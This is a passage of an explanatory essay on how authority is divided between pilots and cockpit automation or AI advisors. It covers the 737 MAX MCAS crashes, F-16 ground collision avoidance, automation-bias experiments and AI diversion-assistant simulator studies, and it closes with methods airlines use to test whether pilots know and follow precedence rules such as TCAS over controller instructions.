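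The pilots on this earlier flight dealt with MCAS without knowing it existed, although one success doesn't show that most crews would have managed it. The second accident shows that knowing about the switches might not be enough. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines about the fault and directed crews to the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another 737 MAX, discussed the switches after the second MCAS activation and apparently used them. But the aircraft was already trimmed nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling back to stay level. With the trim motor off, they could trim only by turning a wheel by hand. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder captured two short electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were back on. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed the nose down again. All 157 people on board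 died.

As at Nagoya, switching off the automation left the pilots with the trim it had set. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise unwanted trimming, relieve the control forces at once and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but didn't simulate the sensor failure that triggered MCAS in the accidents. The test pilots didn't face the stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings that the airline crews faced.

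Boeing also expected pilots to recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway, but in the accidents the trimming paused each time a pilot used the trim switch. A pilot could reasonably have concluded that the switch was working.

Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes an Indonesian investigator, Nurcahyo Utomo, on the nine factors in the official report: "The nine factors have to happen together." If so, removing any one of them, whether it concerned the crew, maintenance or design, would have prevented the crash, but they may not have been equally easy to remove. Better information would have helped the Lion Air crew, but they would still have had to use it while handling several alarms at once. If MCAS had compared two sensors, it wouldn't have activated. Boeing (2019) made that change, limited MCAS to one activation per event and let pilots override it with the control column.

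### Systems built to take control

MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle more predictably and overrode the pilot as a side effect of a false reading, whereas the automatic ground collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter is designed to override the pilot. The US Air Force developed the system with NASA and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, and began fielding it in 2014.

The system is conventional automation. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain and continually checks whether a recovery would still clear the ground. It waits until almost the last moment, then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity (5 g). The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the stick. Control returns to the pilot afterwards.

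The Air Force, which operates the system, and Lockheed Martin, which makes it, credit it with saving more than ten pilots. In a recorded case from 2016, a student over Arizona blacked out in a hard turn, and the F-16 dived at high speed while an instructor in another aircraft called for a recovery. The system then pulled the aircraft out of the dive. The count of pilots saved doesn't measure how often the system pulls up when it shouldn't.

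Designers made the system activate late so that it wouldn't interfere with normal flying, including low passes that a cautious autopilot might interrupt. This matters for authority because, by the time the system acts, a conscious pilot who meant to pull up would almost certainly have done so. The system doesn't need to detect whether the pilot has fainted, become disoriented or been looking elsewhere, because each calls for the same manoeuvre.

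Garmin Autoland takes over for much longer, since it has to choose an airport, fly there and land. It activated automatically in a King Air that lost cabin pressure over Colorado on 20 December 2025, although both pilots were still able to fly.

Garmin confirmed that Autoland had activated and landed the aircraft. According to the operator, the crew left it on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed. The operator also said the pilots could disconnect the system and fly the aircraft themselves, but couldn't take back only some of its functions. If the operator's account is right, the pilots were conscious and made an informed decision to let the automation finish. The automatic takeover was still prompted by a wrong conclusion about their condition, and it did no harm partly because they understood the system and could have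 stopped it.

### When the trigger is the pilot's condition

Future systems may monitor the pilot directly. Midwood (2026), in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, proposes two pieces of software for this. A "pilot digital twin", a computer model of the individual pilot, would use heart rate, eye movements and other data to estimate states such as fatigue and overload and forecast how they will change, but it could not command the aircraft. A separate flight-management system would combine the twin's estimates with information about the aircraft and mission, and could act within preset limits.

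The system's response would depend on the strength of the evidence. With weak signs of overload, it might only continue monitoring. With moderate confidence, it could simplify the displays or postpone a minor task. With strong evidence of severe danger, it could recommend handing over a task or start an emergency mode that the rules already permit. Midwood wants rules for each scenario to determine who has authority, and wants pilots to see clearly whether the system is advising, asking for consent or acting under emergency powers.

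Suppose the rules allow the system to level the aircraft if the pilot blacks out at low altitude, but not if the pilot is merely overloaded. Pilots would then know what to expect, and crews could practise both cases. But the system would still have to determine which case applies, and a pilot under high acceleration who isn't answering the radio may be unconscious or just very busy.

Physiological data may not show clearly whether the automation should take control. Midwood notes that such signals are indirect, vary between people and can reflect several processes at once. If a system abruptly takes control because it infers overload, it could surprise the pilot and make the pilot less willing to rely on it later, but a system that always waits for confirmation would be of little use when a pilot suddenly loses consciousness.

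False alarms could easily outnumber real emergencies because incapacitation is so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot becomes incapacitated on one flight in 100,000, and that a monitor detects every case but wrongly flags a healthy pilot on one flight in 1,000. Over 100,000 flights, it would make about one correct detection and 100 false ones. If each detection led to an automatic takeover, pilots would mostly experience takeovers when they were fine.

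Requiring a second sign of danger would help. The system might act only if the pilot appears unconscious and the aircraft is heading for the ground, which would combine the monitor with the logic of the F-16 system. Another safeguard is to make the takeover gradual and reversible. Midwood predicts that this would be more resilient than an abrupt transfer, except when there is no time for it, and suggests experiments to measure startle, workload and how well pilots take back control. The paper is a proposal without experimental results, so it does not test this prediction.

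### Who could overrule whom

| Case | Could the pilots overrule the automation? | Could the automation overrule the pilots? | Did the pilots know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 072 | Yes. Holding the levers back worked only while the pilot held them. | Yes, once a lever slipped free. | The pilot knew the thrust needed holding back, but may not have expected the go-around. |
| Nagoya | Yes, by disconnecting the autopilots and trimming back. Pushing the wheel moved only the elevators. | In effect, yes, because the stabiliser overpowered the elevators. | Probably not. The captain knew the mode, but neither pilot seems to have known where the stabiliser was. |
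| Lion Air 610 | Yes, with the cutout switches. The trim switch only interrupted MCAS. | Yes, repeatedly. | No. Their manuals didn't mention MCAS. |
| Ethiopian 302 | Yes, but they also had to correct the trim by hand. | Yes, once the electric trim was back on. | Partly. They knew about the cutout switches. |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | Yes, with a switch on the stick, if conscious. | Yes, until the pilot cancels. | Yes. Taking control is the system's stated purpose. |
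| King Air with Autoland | Yes, by disconnecting it. | Yes, until the pilots disconnect it. | Yes, according to the operator. |
| Midwood's proposed fighter | Usually. Some emergency functions could be exempt. | Only within limits set in advance. | They would have to learn the rules for each scenario. |

How much power the automation had doesn't explain which cases ended badly. The F-16's automatic 5 g pull-up is far more forceful than anything MCAS did, but the pilot knows that the system may take over and can cancel it with one switch, and the manoeuvre ends once the aircraft is clear of the ground. On the 737 MAX, the obvious correction appeared to work and then failed five seconds later. At Nagoya, pushing harder brought more trim in the opposite direction.

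## When the AI only advises

An AI system that only gives advice can't trim a stabiliser or hold a thrust lever forward, and the pilot is free to ignore it. It therefore has no formal authority, but it may still have a lot of influence. A captain who accepts every recommendation unchecked has in effect let the system decide. Captains can also reject good advice out of habit, in which case they get no benefit from the system.

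A pilot's agreement with the AI doesn't show that its advice influenced the decision, because the pilot may have reached the same answer independently. To measure this influence, researchers compare pilots who see the advice with similar pilots who don't. These experiments were small and took place in simulators, and the earliest used conventional automation rather than AI.

### Automation bias

Automation bias means using a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing information. It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the pilot acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an omission error, the pilot misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

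The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s. In an experiment published in 1998, they and their colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed without warning, for example by not loading a new altitude correctly. The pilots missed about 55 percent of these failures. Every pilot who received a false engine fire message eventually shut the engine down, even though the other engine indications were normal. Yet in a questionnaire, the pilots said that such a message alone wouldn't be enough to diagnose a fire. About two-thirds of them remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared.

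All of these pilots had the automation, so the experiment couldn't show how many errors they would have made without it. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick addressed this in 1999 with students doing a simplified flying task. Students who had only the instruments missed 3 percent of events. Students who also had a usually reliable computer aid missed 41 percent of the events that the aid failed to report. When the aid gave wrong advice, they followed it 65 percent of the time, even though the instruments were correct.

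Relying on a good aid can be reasonable, since nobody can check everything. It becomes a bias when the pilot skips a quick look at another instrument that would have exposed the aid's error.

### Advice on where to divert

The most detailed test of AI-style advice to airline pilots concerns diversions. Zhang, Feger and colleagues recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines for *Beyond Recommendations* (2024). All but two were first officers, and the group's median experience was 2,500 flight hours. Each pilot flew three scenarios alone in an Airbus A320 simulator, with a tablet that compared nearby airports by runway, weather, flying time and remaining fuel.

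The "AI" on the tablet was a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, not machine learning. It added up weighted scores for each airport and penalised a missed criterion more than it rewarded a comfortable margin. It used so many criteria that pilots would still have struggled to work out why one airport came top.

Zhang and colleagues divided the pilots into four groups of eight, each with a different version of the tablet. One version offered a finished recommendation once an emergency had begun. Another gave continuous support by highlighting possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, but it never recommended an airport. A third combined the two, and the fourth showed only the data.

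| Version | During normal flight | After the emergency | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved in the engine failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No airport table | Plain table | 1 of 8 | |
| Recommendations | No airport table | Ranked table with up to three recommended airports | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | Table with highlights | Highlights adjusted to the emergency | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
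| Both | Table with highlights | Ranked table with recommendations | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

The Hanover column comes from the third scenario, in which a power cut closes Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system recommended nearby Hanover. But every other flight bound for Hamburg also needed somewhere to land, and in the real event behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up. The system did not consider traffic, which pilots could have allowed for because the researchers had told them that it considered only what was in the table. A pilot who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was running out of room.

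Six of the eight pilots who saw only recommendations chose Hanover anyway, against one of the eight without AI. Some of the six may have had other reasons, since the airline also listed Hanover among its preferred airports when pilots asked. But pilots in every group could ask, so this doesn't easily explain the difference. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The sixfold ratio has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.92 to 39, and the increases in the other two AI groups weren't statistically significant.

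The two pilots in the recommendation group who did think of traffic had set the recommendations aside and come up with their own options first. Zhang and colleagues call this forward reasoning, which goes from the situation to a choice. A pilot who starts with the recommended airport and looks for objections is reasoning backward, and is less likely to think of an objection that isn't on the screen.

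The system still influenced pilots when it didn't give a recommendation. It highlighted slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, which was otherwise a good choice. Pilots knew the runways were usable but found the red hard to ignore, and one said it had made Hanover look more attractive.

The second scenario shows why the comparison group matters. A passenger has a heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the system recommends Casablanca. Four other pilots the researchers had consulted beforehand preferred Faro in Portugal or a return to Tenerife. In the simulator, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight without AI. The recommendation matched the pilots' judgment but had little visible effect on their choice. Some participants thought their colleagues were unreasonably reluctant to divert to Africa. A pilot who rejected Casablanca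 for that reason would have delayed the passenger by about ten minutes. This would be underreliance, which means rejecting advice worth following.

There is only weak evidence that a recommendation alone saves time. In the engine failure scenario, pilots decided faster with all three AI versions than with the plain table, but the evidence was weaker for recommendations alone (p = 0.066), which were no faster than continuous support. In the medical emergency, pilots with both forms of help decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone, though this evidence was also fairly weak (p = 0.073). Many of the pilots with both had already chosen Casablanca during normal flight in case of an emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots who saw the recommendation without a plan in mind had to check it first. With the Hamburg closure, there was no time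 pressure, and the versions didn't differ in speed.

Continuous support also has a weakness. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine. By then the aircraft had moved, so their earlier picture of the airports was out of date. Pilots who were planning for an urgent landing were also poorly prepared for Hamburg, where they needed an airport convenient for the passengers.

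Participants suggested hiding the recommendation until the pilot had made a choice. One compared this to a captain who keeps quiet so that the first officer will offer an independent opinion. Another approach let pilots edit the criteria and see whether the ranking changed. One pilot tried to make the system recommend his preferred airport, failed, and reconsidered. Testing advice this way is probably better than just accepting or rejecting it, though pilots could also adjust the criteria until they got the answer they wanted.

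HAIKU, an EU project on teamwork between people and AI in aviation, has worked on a similar assistant. dos Reis, Hentati and colleagues (2024) describe ongoing work on the assistant, which is meant to help pilots change route around bad weather or divert when their destination is unavailable. In another simulator study, DLR (2025) tested the AIR-DA assistant with 21 commercial pilots in autumn 2025, partly to find out how much pilots need to know about an assistant's AI before they trust it. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* reported that the team was still evaluating the data.

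### A warning that rarely came

Another EU project, SafeTeam, tested an assistant that warns of unstable approaches. An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast, off the descent path or not set up for landing at a set height, here 1,000 feet above the airport. The crew should then abandon the landing and go around. The assistant used a machine-learning model trained on Airbus A320 flights. When the aircraft was about four nautical miles from the runway, the assistant showed the word "STABILIZE" in yellow on the main flight display if the model predicted an unstable approach.

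In *Human-machine collaboration in destabilized approaches* (Beller, Bjurling and colleagues, 2025), five airline pilots flew 24 simulator approaches, eight of which were unstable. The model flagged only one of the eight and raised one false alarm. It had caught 53 percent of unstable approaches in airline data, but the simulator represented a smaller aircraft, a Dornier 728, and the researchers had adjusted the model to compensate.

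The only go-around was on the approach that the model had correctly flagged. The pilot said they were already deciding to go around when the warning helped confirm the decision. The report's abstract claims a benefit for go-around compliance, but according to its discussion, there were too few cases to measure one.

None of the seven missed approaches ended in a go-around. They look like omission errors, but some may have been flown without the assistant. Each pilot was meant to fly half of the approaches without it, and the report doesn't give separate results for the missed ones. Pilots may also have continued for ordinary reasons, such as a brief excess of speed that they expected to correct.

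Pilots rated their awareness of the situation higher with the assistant on, at 9.6 against 8.2 on a scale from 1 to 11. The difference was statistically significant, but the analysis covered only four pilots. The result is odd because the system displayed so few warnings. The pilots may have paid more attention because they knew the assistant was there, or they may have taken a blank display to mean that all was well. The second explanation would be worrying, since the model missed most of the unstable approaches.

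False and late warnings could also do harm. One pilot feared that while a crew searched for a fault that didn't exist, some other value might drift out of limits. The pilot also thought a late "stabilize" message could encourage crews to believe they could still save the approach. Pilots asked for a warning at six miles that named the problem, such as excess speed.

Pilots may also rely too little on an AI that only advises. SafeTeam's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) reports that pilots in focus groups said they usually recognise unstable approaches and know what to do. It warns that pilots may disregard the assistant if they see it as unreliable or unnecessary. However, the simulator flights suggest that pilots who recognise an unstable approach don't always abandon it, so a reliable warning might still help pilots who think they don't need one.

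### Four minutes to choose an airport

Suppose an airliner is circling near its destination when the airport closes. It has fuel for 65 minutes and should land with 30 minutes' worth in reserve. Airport A is 25 minutes away and Airport B is 31. The AI recommends A, but the captain prefers B, suspecting that other diverted flights will crowd A.

The crew can wait 10 minutes before leaving for A (65 − 30 − 25) but only four before leaving for B (65 − 30 − 31). After four minutes, the crew can no longer choose B without using the reserve, so delay favours A, the AI's recommendation, even though the AI has no authority.

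The outcome depends on what the airline's procedure specifies. In the table, the captain is assumed to be slow to decide or distracted by a call from the cabin.

| What the procedure settles | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The captain waits for more information. The first officer assumes the recommendation stands unless the captain rejects it, and enters the route to A. | The aircraft goes to A, though neither pilot has deliberately chosen it. |
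| Who decides | The captain chooses B after six minutes. | The aircraft would land at B with 28 minutes of fuel, two below the reserve. |
| Who decides, and by when | The first officer calls out the deadline at three minutes. The captain is on the phone and doesn't answer. | The aircraft is still circling at four minutes, because the first officer doesn't know what to do next. |
| Who decides, by when, and what happens otherwise | The first officer calls out the deadline, gets no answer and turns towards A, as agreed. | The aircraft would land at A with 37 minutes of fuel. |

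Following the complete procedure doesn't guarantee that the crew will choose the best airport. If A really is full, turning towards it wastes fuel, so the first officer should ask the controller about traffic at once, while the captain compares the airports. The controller may well answer within three minutes and settle the disagreement. The captain has a good reason to reject the recommendation if A is crowded, but no longer has the main objection to it if A has room.

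A default of "follow the AI unless the captain objects" would turn advice into a command whenever the captain was too busy to object. A default of "go to the nearest suitable airport" also leads to airport A in this case, but it doesn't depend on the AI's ranking, and the crew can check it against the map.

The 82 seconds the display saved in Zhang and colleagues' medical emergency scenario would help, since that is about a third of the four minutes. But their pilots only had to announce a decision, while a real crew would also have to agree on it, enter the route and tell the controller.

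### Without a second pilot

In this procedure, the first officer watches the clock, calls the controller and acts if the captain doesn't respond. Manufacturers have proposed flights on which no second pilot would be available to do this. In extended minimum crew operations, one pilot would fly the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole flight alone.

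EASA commissioned a study of both ideas, which included experiments in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. In June 2025 the agency announced that, for the first idea, safety equivalent to two-pilot flying "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. Its main concerns included cross-checks, fatigue, incapacitation and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. In the diversion example, a colleague who has just woken up might need most of the four minutes to understand the problem.

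For the same study, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) examined single-pilot operations in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*. They expect aircraft systems to take over some, but not all, cross-checks of predictable tasks. The pilot would have to do the rest alone, and they warn that a pilot checking their own work could be the common cause of the errors. A captain who wrongly believes that the AI has considered traffic will probably still believe it when reviewing the decision.

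The AI can't easily provide the missing check either. It could compare the route the pilot entered with the airport the pilot chose. But if its recommendation leaves out traffic, having the same system review it won't correct the omission. A second system with different data or a person on the ground might help, although Rutten and colleagues point out that help from the ground would depend on a secure and reliable link.

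Human colleagues also notice things that nobody has assigned them to check. In *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* (Communications of the ACM), the researcher Sami Makaleinen describes pilots constantly comparing perceptions, for instance by asking what the controller just said. In a survey that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots reported spotting subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey didn't define the term, and the answers probably include severe tiredness, which also makes a pilot a poor judge of advice.

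Startle is another such case. A sudden event such as a bird strike can leave a pilot briefly unable to think or act properly. HAIKU's second cockpit assistant, FOCUS, is meant to help pilots through this. *FOCUS* (Duchevet, Vo and colleagues, 2024) notes that a single pilot would have to handle startle alone. Such an assistant would give advice when the pilot is least able to question it.

Some evidence suggests that a second person helps less than one might hope. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and colleagues published in 2000, pairs of students were just as likely as students working alone to miss events that the automation didn't report and to follow its wrong instructions. The researchers later found much the same with professional pilots. Two people looking at the same confidently worded message can make the same mistake, particularly if each assumes that the other has checked it.

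This weakens the argument that a second pilot protects against automation bias, but it doesn't make the second pilot dispensable. In the survey of mode confusion by Albano et al., when pilots didn't notice their own mistake, a colleague usually pointed it out. In the diversion example, a first officer can also call the controller and enforce the deadline, neither of which requires spotting the AI's error. If the captain is alone, the AI could announce the deadline, but it would also have to turn the aircraft if the captain didn't answer. That would go beyond advising, and the airline would have to decide whether to give the AI that authority.

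## How lack of preparedness is found

Once an airline has decided what an AI system may do when the captain doesn't answer, its pilots need to know the rule and be able to act on it. Even experienced pilots with a clear rule may fail to do so. On 10 June 2011, a controller's error put an Airbus A319 and a small business jet on conflicting tracks over Switzerland. The jet's collision avoidance system (TCAS) commanded a climb, but the crew followed a controller's clearance to descend. The aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, both of the jet's pilots were managers at its operator, Hahn Air, and their descent violated company procedures. Investigators found no explanation for the crew's decision to descend.

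The crew could have gone wrong at any of four points, which can be treated as four parts of preparedness:

1. Knowing the rule of precedence. In this case, the TCAS resolution advisory takes priority over the controller.
2. Recognising that the rule applies. The pilot has to notice that the controller's clearance conflicts with a command that is still active.
3. Being able to carry it out. On most aircraft this means disconnecting the autopilot, reaching the commanded rate of climb and telling the controller.
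4. Doing so under time pressure, which here means starting within about five seconds while someone is talking on the radio.

Each gap needs a different remedy. A lecture helps a pilot who doesn't know the rule, but not one who knows it and still climbs too slowly. Airlines and researchers have at least nine ways to look for these gaps, and none of them finds every gap.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
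|---|---|---|
| Attitude questionnaire | What pilots think of a system and of their own skills | Whether they know the rule or could apply it |
| Interview | Wrong beliefs about authority, and where they come from | Lapses that pilots haven't noticed in themselves |
| Knowledge test | Ignorance of the rule | Recognition, handling and speed |
| Questions in a paused simulator | Whether the pilot has recognised the situation | Whether the pilot would have acted in time |
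| Eye tracking | Whether the pilot looked at the relevant display | Whether the pilot understood it |
| Surprise scenario | Whether all four parts work together | Which part failed |
| Instructor grading | Poor handling that pilots overlook in themselves | The belief behind an action, unless the instructor asks |
| Flight data | Slow, weak or wrong handling on real flights | The reason for it |
| Incident reports | Conflicts that nobody thought of testing | Errors that nobody noticed or reported |

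Most of the evidence from these methods concerns conventional automation. Researchers studying AI have mainly asked pilots about their attitudes, and none of the studies described here tested whether pilots know who has authority when they disagree with an AI system.

### Trust in AI and knowledge of the rule

Miller, Holley and colleagues (2025), in *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck*, surveyed 220 pilots online between November 2024 and August 2025. About three-quarters were airline captains or first officers. Fifty-two percent of respondents said they trusted AI to assist with pilot tasks, 29 percent were neutral and 19 percent said they distrusted it. Only 17 percent said they would trust an AI agent's decision as much as a human's.

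Some of the paper's headline figures are too high because they count neutral answers as agreement. According to the text, 73 percent of pilots believe that AI can make accurate and timely decisions, but the paper's table shows that 35 percent were confident of this and 39 percent were neutral.

The survey can't show whether pilots know who is in charge, because it had no question about this. Three pilots could all say they trust AI to assist them, while one believes that a pilot may always reject its advice, another believes that its advice takes priority as a resolution advisory does, and the third has no idea. A pilot who distrusts AI may know the rule perfectly. Ninety-three percent said it was important to be able to override AI decisions and stay engaged, but pilots could want this strongly without knowing whether a particular system allows an override or how to perform one.

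It is also unclear which systems the pilots had in mind when they answered. The survey's introduction gave an enhanced ground proximity warning system as an example of simple AI, although such systems use conventional logic and have been in cockpits for decades. A pilot thinking of that system has good reason to trust it, and much more evidence to rely on than one thinking of an experimental digital co-pilot.

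Miller and colleagues consider a trust rating of 52 percent too low and want pilots to develop calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how well a system performs. But judging whether trust is calibrated also requires a measure of the system's performance, since 52 percent may be too high for an assistant that is wrong half the time.

### What pilots say about their own skills

Self-assessment has similar problems in cockpits with conventional automation. IATA, the airlines' trade association, surveyed 5,650 pilots for its *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020). Of those who rated their own manual flying, 68 percent called it good or very good. IATA says that simulator grades from airline instructors are less favorable, but gives no figures.

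Thirty-seven percent of the pilots who answered another question said they had at some point been reluctant to disconnect the autopilot. Some mentioned a lack of practice, but others blamed fatigue, bad weather, company policy or the fear of a warning letter. A pilot who fears a warning letter may have the skills to take over and still not do it, and more simulator practice wouldn't change that.

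Collision advisories allow a rough comparison between what pilots report and what they do. From 3,800 responses to a survey covering the five years to 2017, Eurocontrol estimated that pilots fail to follow about 11 percent of advisories. In the later radar study by Michalski and Drozdowski, 41 percent of pilots' responses to advisories were weak, absent or in the wrong direction after eight seconds, even by the measure that allows for reaction time. Part of the difference probably comes from pilots who climbed or descended too gently. They would say they had followed the advisory, but Michalski and Drozdowski counted their response as weak.

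The reasons pilots gave don't fully match the radar data either. In the survey, the most common reason for not following an advisory (45 percent) was that the crew could see the other aircraft or was already avoiding it. This should happen more at low altitude, where aircraft approach each other more slowly. Yet by the stricter radar measure, pilots responded too weakly to 50 of 68 climb and descend commands above about 29,000 feet, compared with 52 of 107 below 10,000. Seeing the other aircraft may explain many deliberate refusals, but it poorly explains the weak responses at high altitude.

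### What interviews add

An interviewer can ask follow-up questions, which helps when a pilot's belief about authority is only partly right. *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, 2021) reports interviews of about 90 minutes each with three test pilots and a former airline pilot, averaging 9,230 flight hours. The pilots worried that AI would reduce their authority and insisted on having the final say. One had objected when engineers proposed to stop an aircraft from entering a forbidden area, because its mission might be there.

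Another said that in a complex emergency the captain decides what is right, "no matter what the regulations say". This is close to the law on emergencies, but a captain who applied this view to every TCAS resolution advisory could cause a collision. A good next question would be whether the captain may also ignore TCAS, and on what grounds.

Interviews are much less useful for finding lapses in attention. The four pilots reported no difficulty monitoring automation, and some were irritated by the question. The researchers advise caution about these answers because many studies have found that pilots do have difficulty with this.

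For *Investigating Young Pilots' Perception, Training, and Reliance on Automation*, a study of conventional automation, Bender, Hayden and colleagues (2025) interviewed four flight instructors and seven trainees, all aged between 19 and 27. The trainees felt prepared to take over when necessary, and six of the seven said they would disconnect the automation and fly by hand if they had trouble with it. The trainees also complained of inconsistent training. The instructors disagreed about how many hours to spend on automation and worried that students relied on it too much.

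"Disconnect and fly" is a sensible habit in a training aircraft, but it can be wrong on an Airbus whose autopilot flies collision advisories, because disconnecting the autopilot stops the automatic avoidance manoeuvre. Airline pilots in the IATA survey gave nearly the opposite answer to a similar question. If they lost track of the situation with the autopilot on, 79 percent would rather keep the automation engaged, mostly to reduce their workload. Either answer could be right, depending on whether the automation is causing the trouble, so neither is good evidence of preparedness.

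Employers can describe gaps that pilots don't see. For the *Pilot training review* (2017), commissioned by the UK regulator, the CAA, consultants interviewed representatives of 16 organisations, including airlines, training schools and the military. They found that pilots still seemed to have difficulty understanding and using automation, even though simulator training focused heavily on it. None of the organisations thought that UK training was unsafe.

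### Expected and unexpected events in the simulator

Simulators let researchers see how pilots respond to emergencies, but how well they respond can depend on whether they know what is coming. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment in which Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams gave 18 active Boeing 747 pilots simulated emergencies such as a stall, wind shear and an engine failure. All 18 responded correctly when the events unfolded as they do in training, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar circumstances.

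The first result shows that the pilots knew the procedures and could carry them out, so their later errors probably came from failing to recognise the emergency or from surprise. Geven emphasised recognition, because routine drills don't let pilots practise identifying an emergency in its different forms. Williams pointed to the difficulty of staying calm. Failure to recognise the emergency and surprise are hard to separate in this experiment, since an unfamiliar event is both harder to recognise and more surprising.

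Pausing the simulator helps instructors test whether a pilot recognizes the situation, separately from how the pilot responds to it. The instructor freezes the flight, blanks the displays so that the pilot can't read off the answers, and asks a few short questions, such as which mode is active, what the controller last said, and whether the assistant would need the pilot's approval if it now began a turn. Some pauses should come when nothing is wrong, so that pilots don't learn to take a pause as a sign of trouble. But a pause gives the pilot time to think, so a correct answer doesn't show that the pilot would have acted soon enough.

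Eye tracking doesn't interrupt the flight, but it records only where the pilot looked. In Sarter's Boeing 747 study, pilots sometimes looked at a new mode but didn't work out what it meant.

Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) combined several methods in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*. Spoofing means transmitting fake satellite signals so that a receiver calculates the wrong position. In the experiment, a trusted system gave wrong information without raising an alarm. The experiment didn't involve AI, but pilots could have the same problem with an AI assistant.

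Thirty student pilots flew a simulated Cessna 172 in three scenarios. In the first, false navigation data led them towards the wrong airport. In the second, it led them towards the wrong one of two parallel runways in poor visibility, while the displayed speed rose. In the third, the displayed speed fell to zero soon after takeoff. The students rated their confidence in GPS before the flights and their workload afterwards. During the flights, a researcher timed their gaze with a stopwatch.

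Beginners took an average of 52 seconds to respond to the false data. Students with a private licence took 47 seconds, and those with a commercial licence or instructor rating took 42. But a faster reaction didn't always lead to a correct diagnosis. At every level, students seemed to assume at first that an instrument had failed, and few were aware of spoofing. An assessor who measured only reaction time would have missed these wrong diagnoses.

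Even the effect of experience on reaction time is uncertain. Durieux and colleagues report it as highly significant (F = 221.90), but comparing the group labels 1, 2 and 3 with the three average times gives exactly that value, and this comparison doesn't test whether the groups differ. The ten-second gap between beginners and advanced students may be real, but this calculation doesn't support it.

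### Instructor grades and flight data

Instructors see errors that pilots wouldn't report, but they can't always tell from an action what the pilot believed. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot may have understood the situation, or may disconnect it whenever anything looks odd. Some instructors Bender and colleagues interviewed therefore judge whether students can justify when and where they use automation, as well as whether they program it correctly.

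Flight data recorders can reveal habits that no one has thought to assess. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a talk by Sunjoo Advani, who runs a training consultancy. In data from one large airline outside Europe, 25 to 30 percent of pilots began using significant rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Airliners normally need little rudder at that stage unless there is a crosswind or an engine has failed. The landings weren't necessarily bad, so a system that flagged only poor landings could have missed the problem.

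This suggests a weakness in handling, the third part of preparedness. It doesn't suggest that the pilots misunderstood who was in control, because they had deliberately disconnected the autopilot. The article doesn't report the wind or the number of flights, so it's hard to tell how many of these inputs were unnecessary.

Advani also surveyed training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both numbers). Thirty percent admitted they had limited knowledge of their pilots' manual flying proficiency. Monitoring flight data can make this proficiency harder to judge. Respondents said pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear the data will show a deviation, and pilots in the IATA survey said much the same. The least confident pilots may then leave the autopilot on, so their data will look excellent until they have to take over.

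Airlines can also use flight data to check how crews respond to collision advisories. IATA planned to add this measure to its shared flight-data dashboard in 2025, using the radar study's method of allowing for reaction time. This would show an airline how often its crews respond weakly, but the airline would still have to ask them why.

### One conflict, two tests

An airline can learn more by testing the same conflict twice. Suppose it wants to know whether 40 pilots would follow TCAS over a controller's instruction. During a routine simulator session, the instructor plays the controller and tells each pilot to descend just as TCAS commands a climb. The pilot has had no warning, and the colleague in the other seat has agreed not to help.

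After the session but before any debriefing, the pilot answers a written question: "TCAS commands a climb and the controller tells you to descend. What do you do?" Asking it before the session would spoil the surprise, and a debriefing would give away the answer.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Correct in the simulator | Wrong in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on paper | 22 | 12 |
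| Wrong on paper | 2 | 4 |

Of the 40 pilots, 34 (85 percent) pass the paper test, but only 24 (60 percent) pass in the simulator. Of the 16 who fail in the simulator, 12 know the rule, so they have a performance gap that another lecture would probably do little to fix. The four who fail both tests have a knowledge gap. They may also have a performance gap, but this can be seen only after they learn the rule. The two who pass only in the simulator may have obeyed the more urgent voice by instinct. They also need to learn the rule, because following instinct could lead to the wrong choice in a different conflict.

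To find out why the 12 failed, the instructor could run a different conflict and pause it just after the TCAS command. Pilots who can't say which commands are active, or don't see that they conflict, have trouble with recognition. The others then fly an advisory that the instructor has announced in advance, with no distractions. Those who still climb too slowly need handling practice. For those who fly it well, the problem was probably surprise or time pressure.

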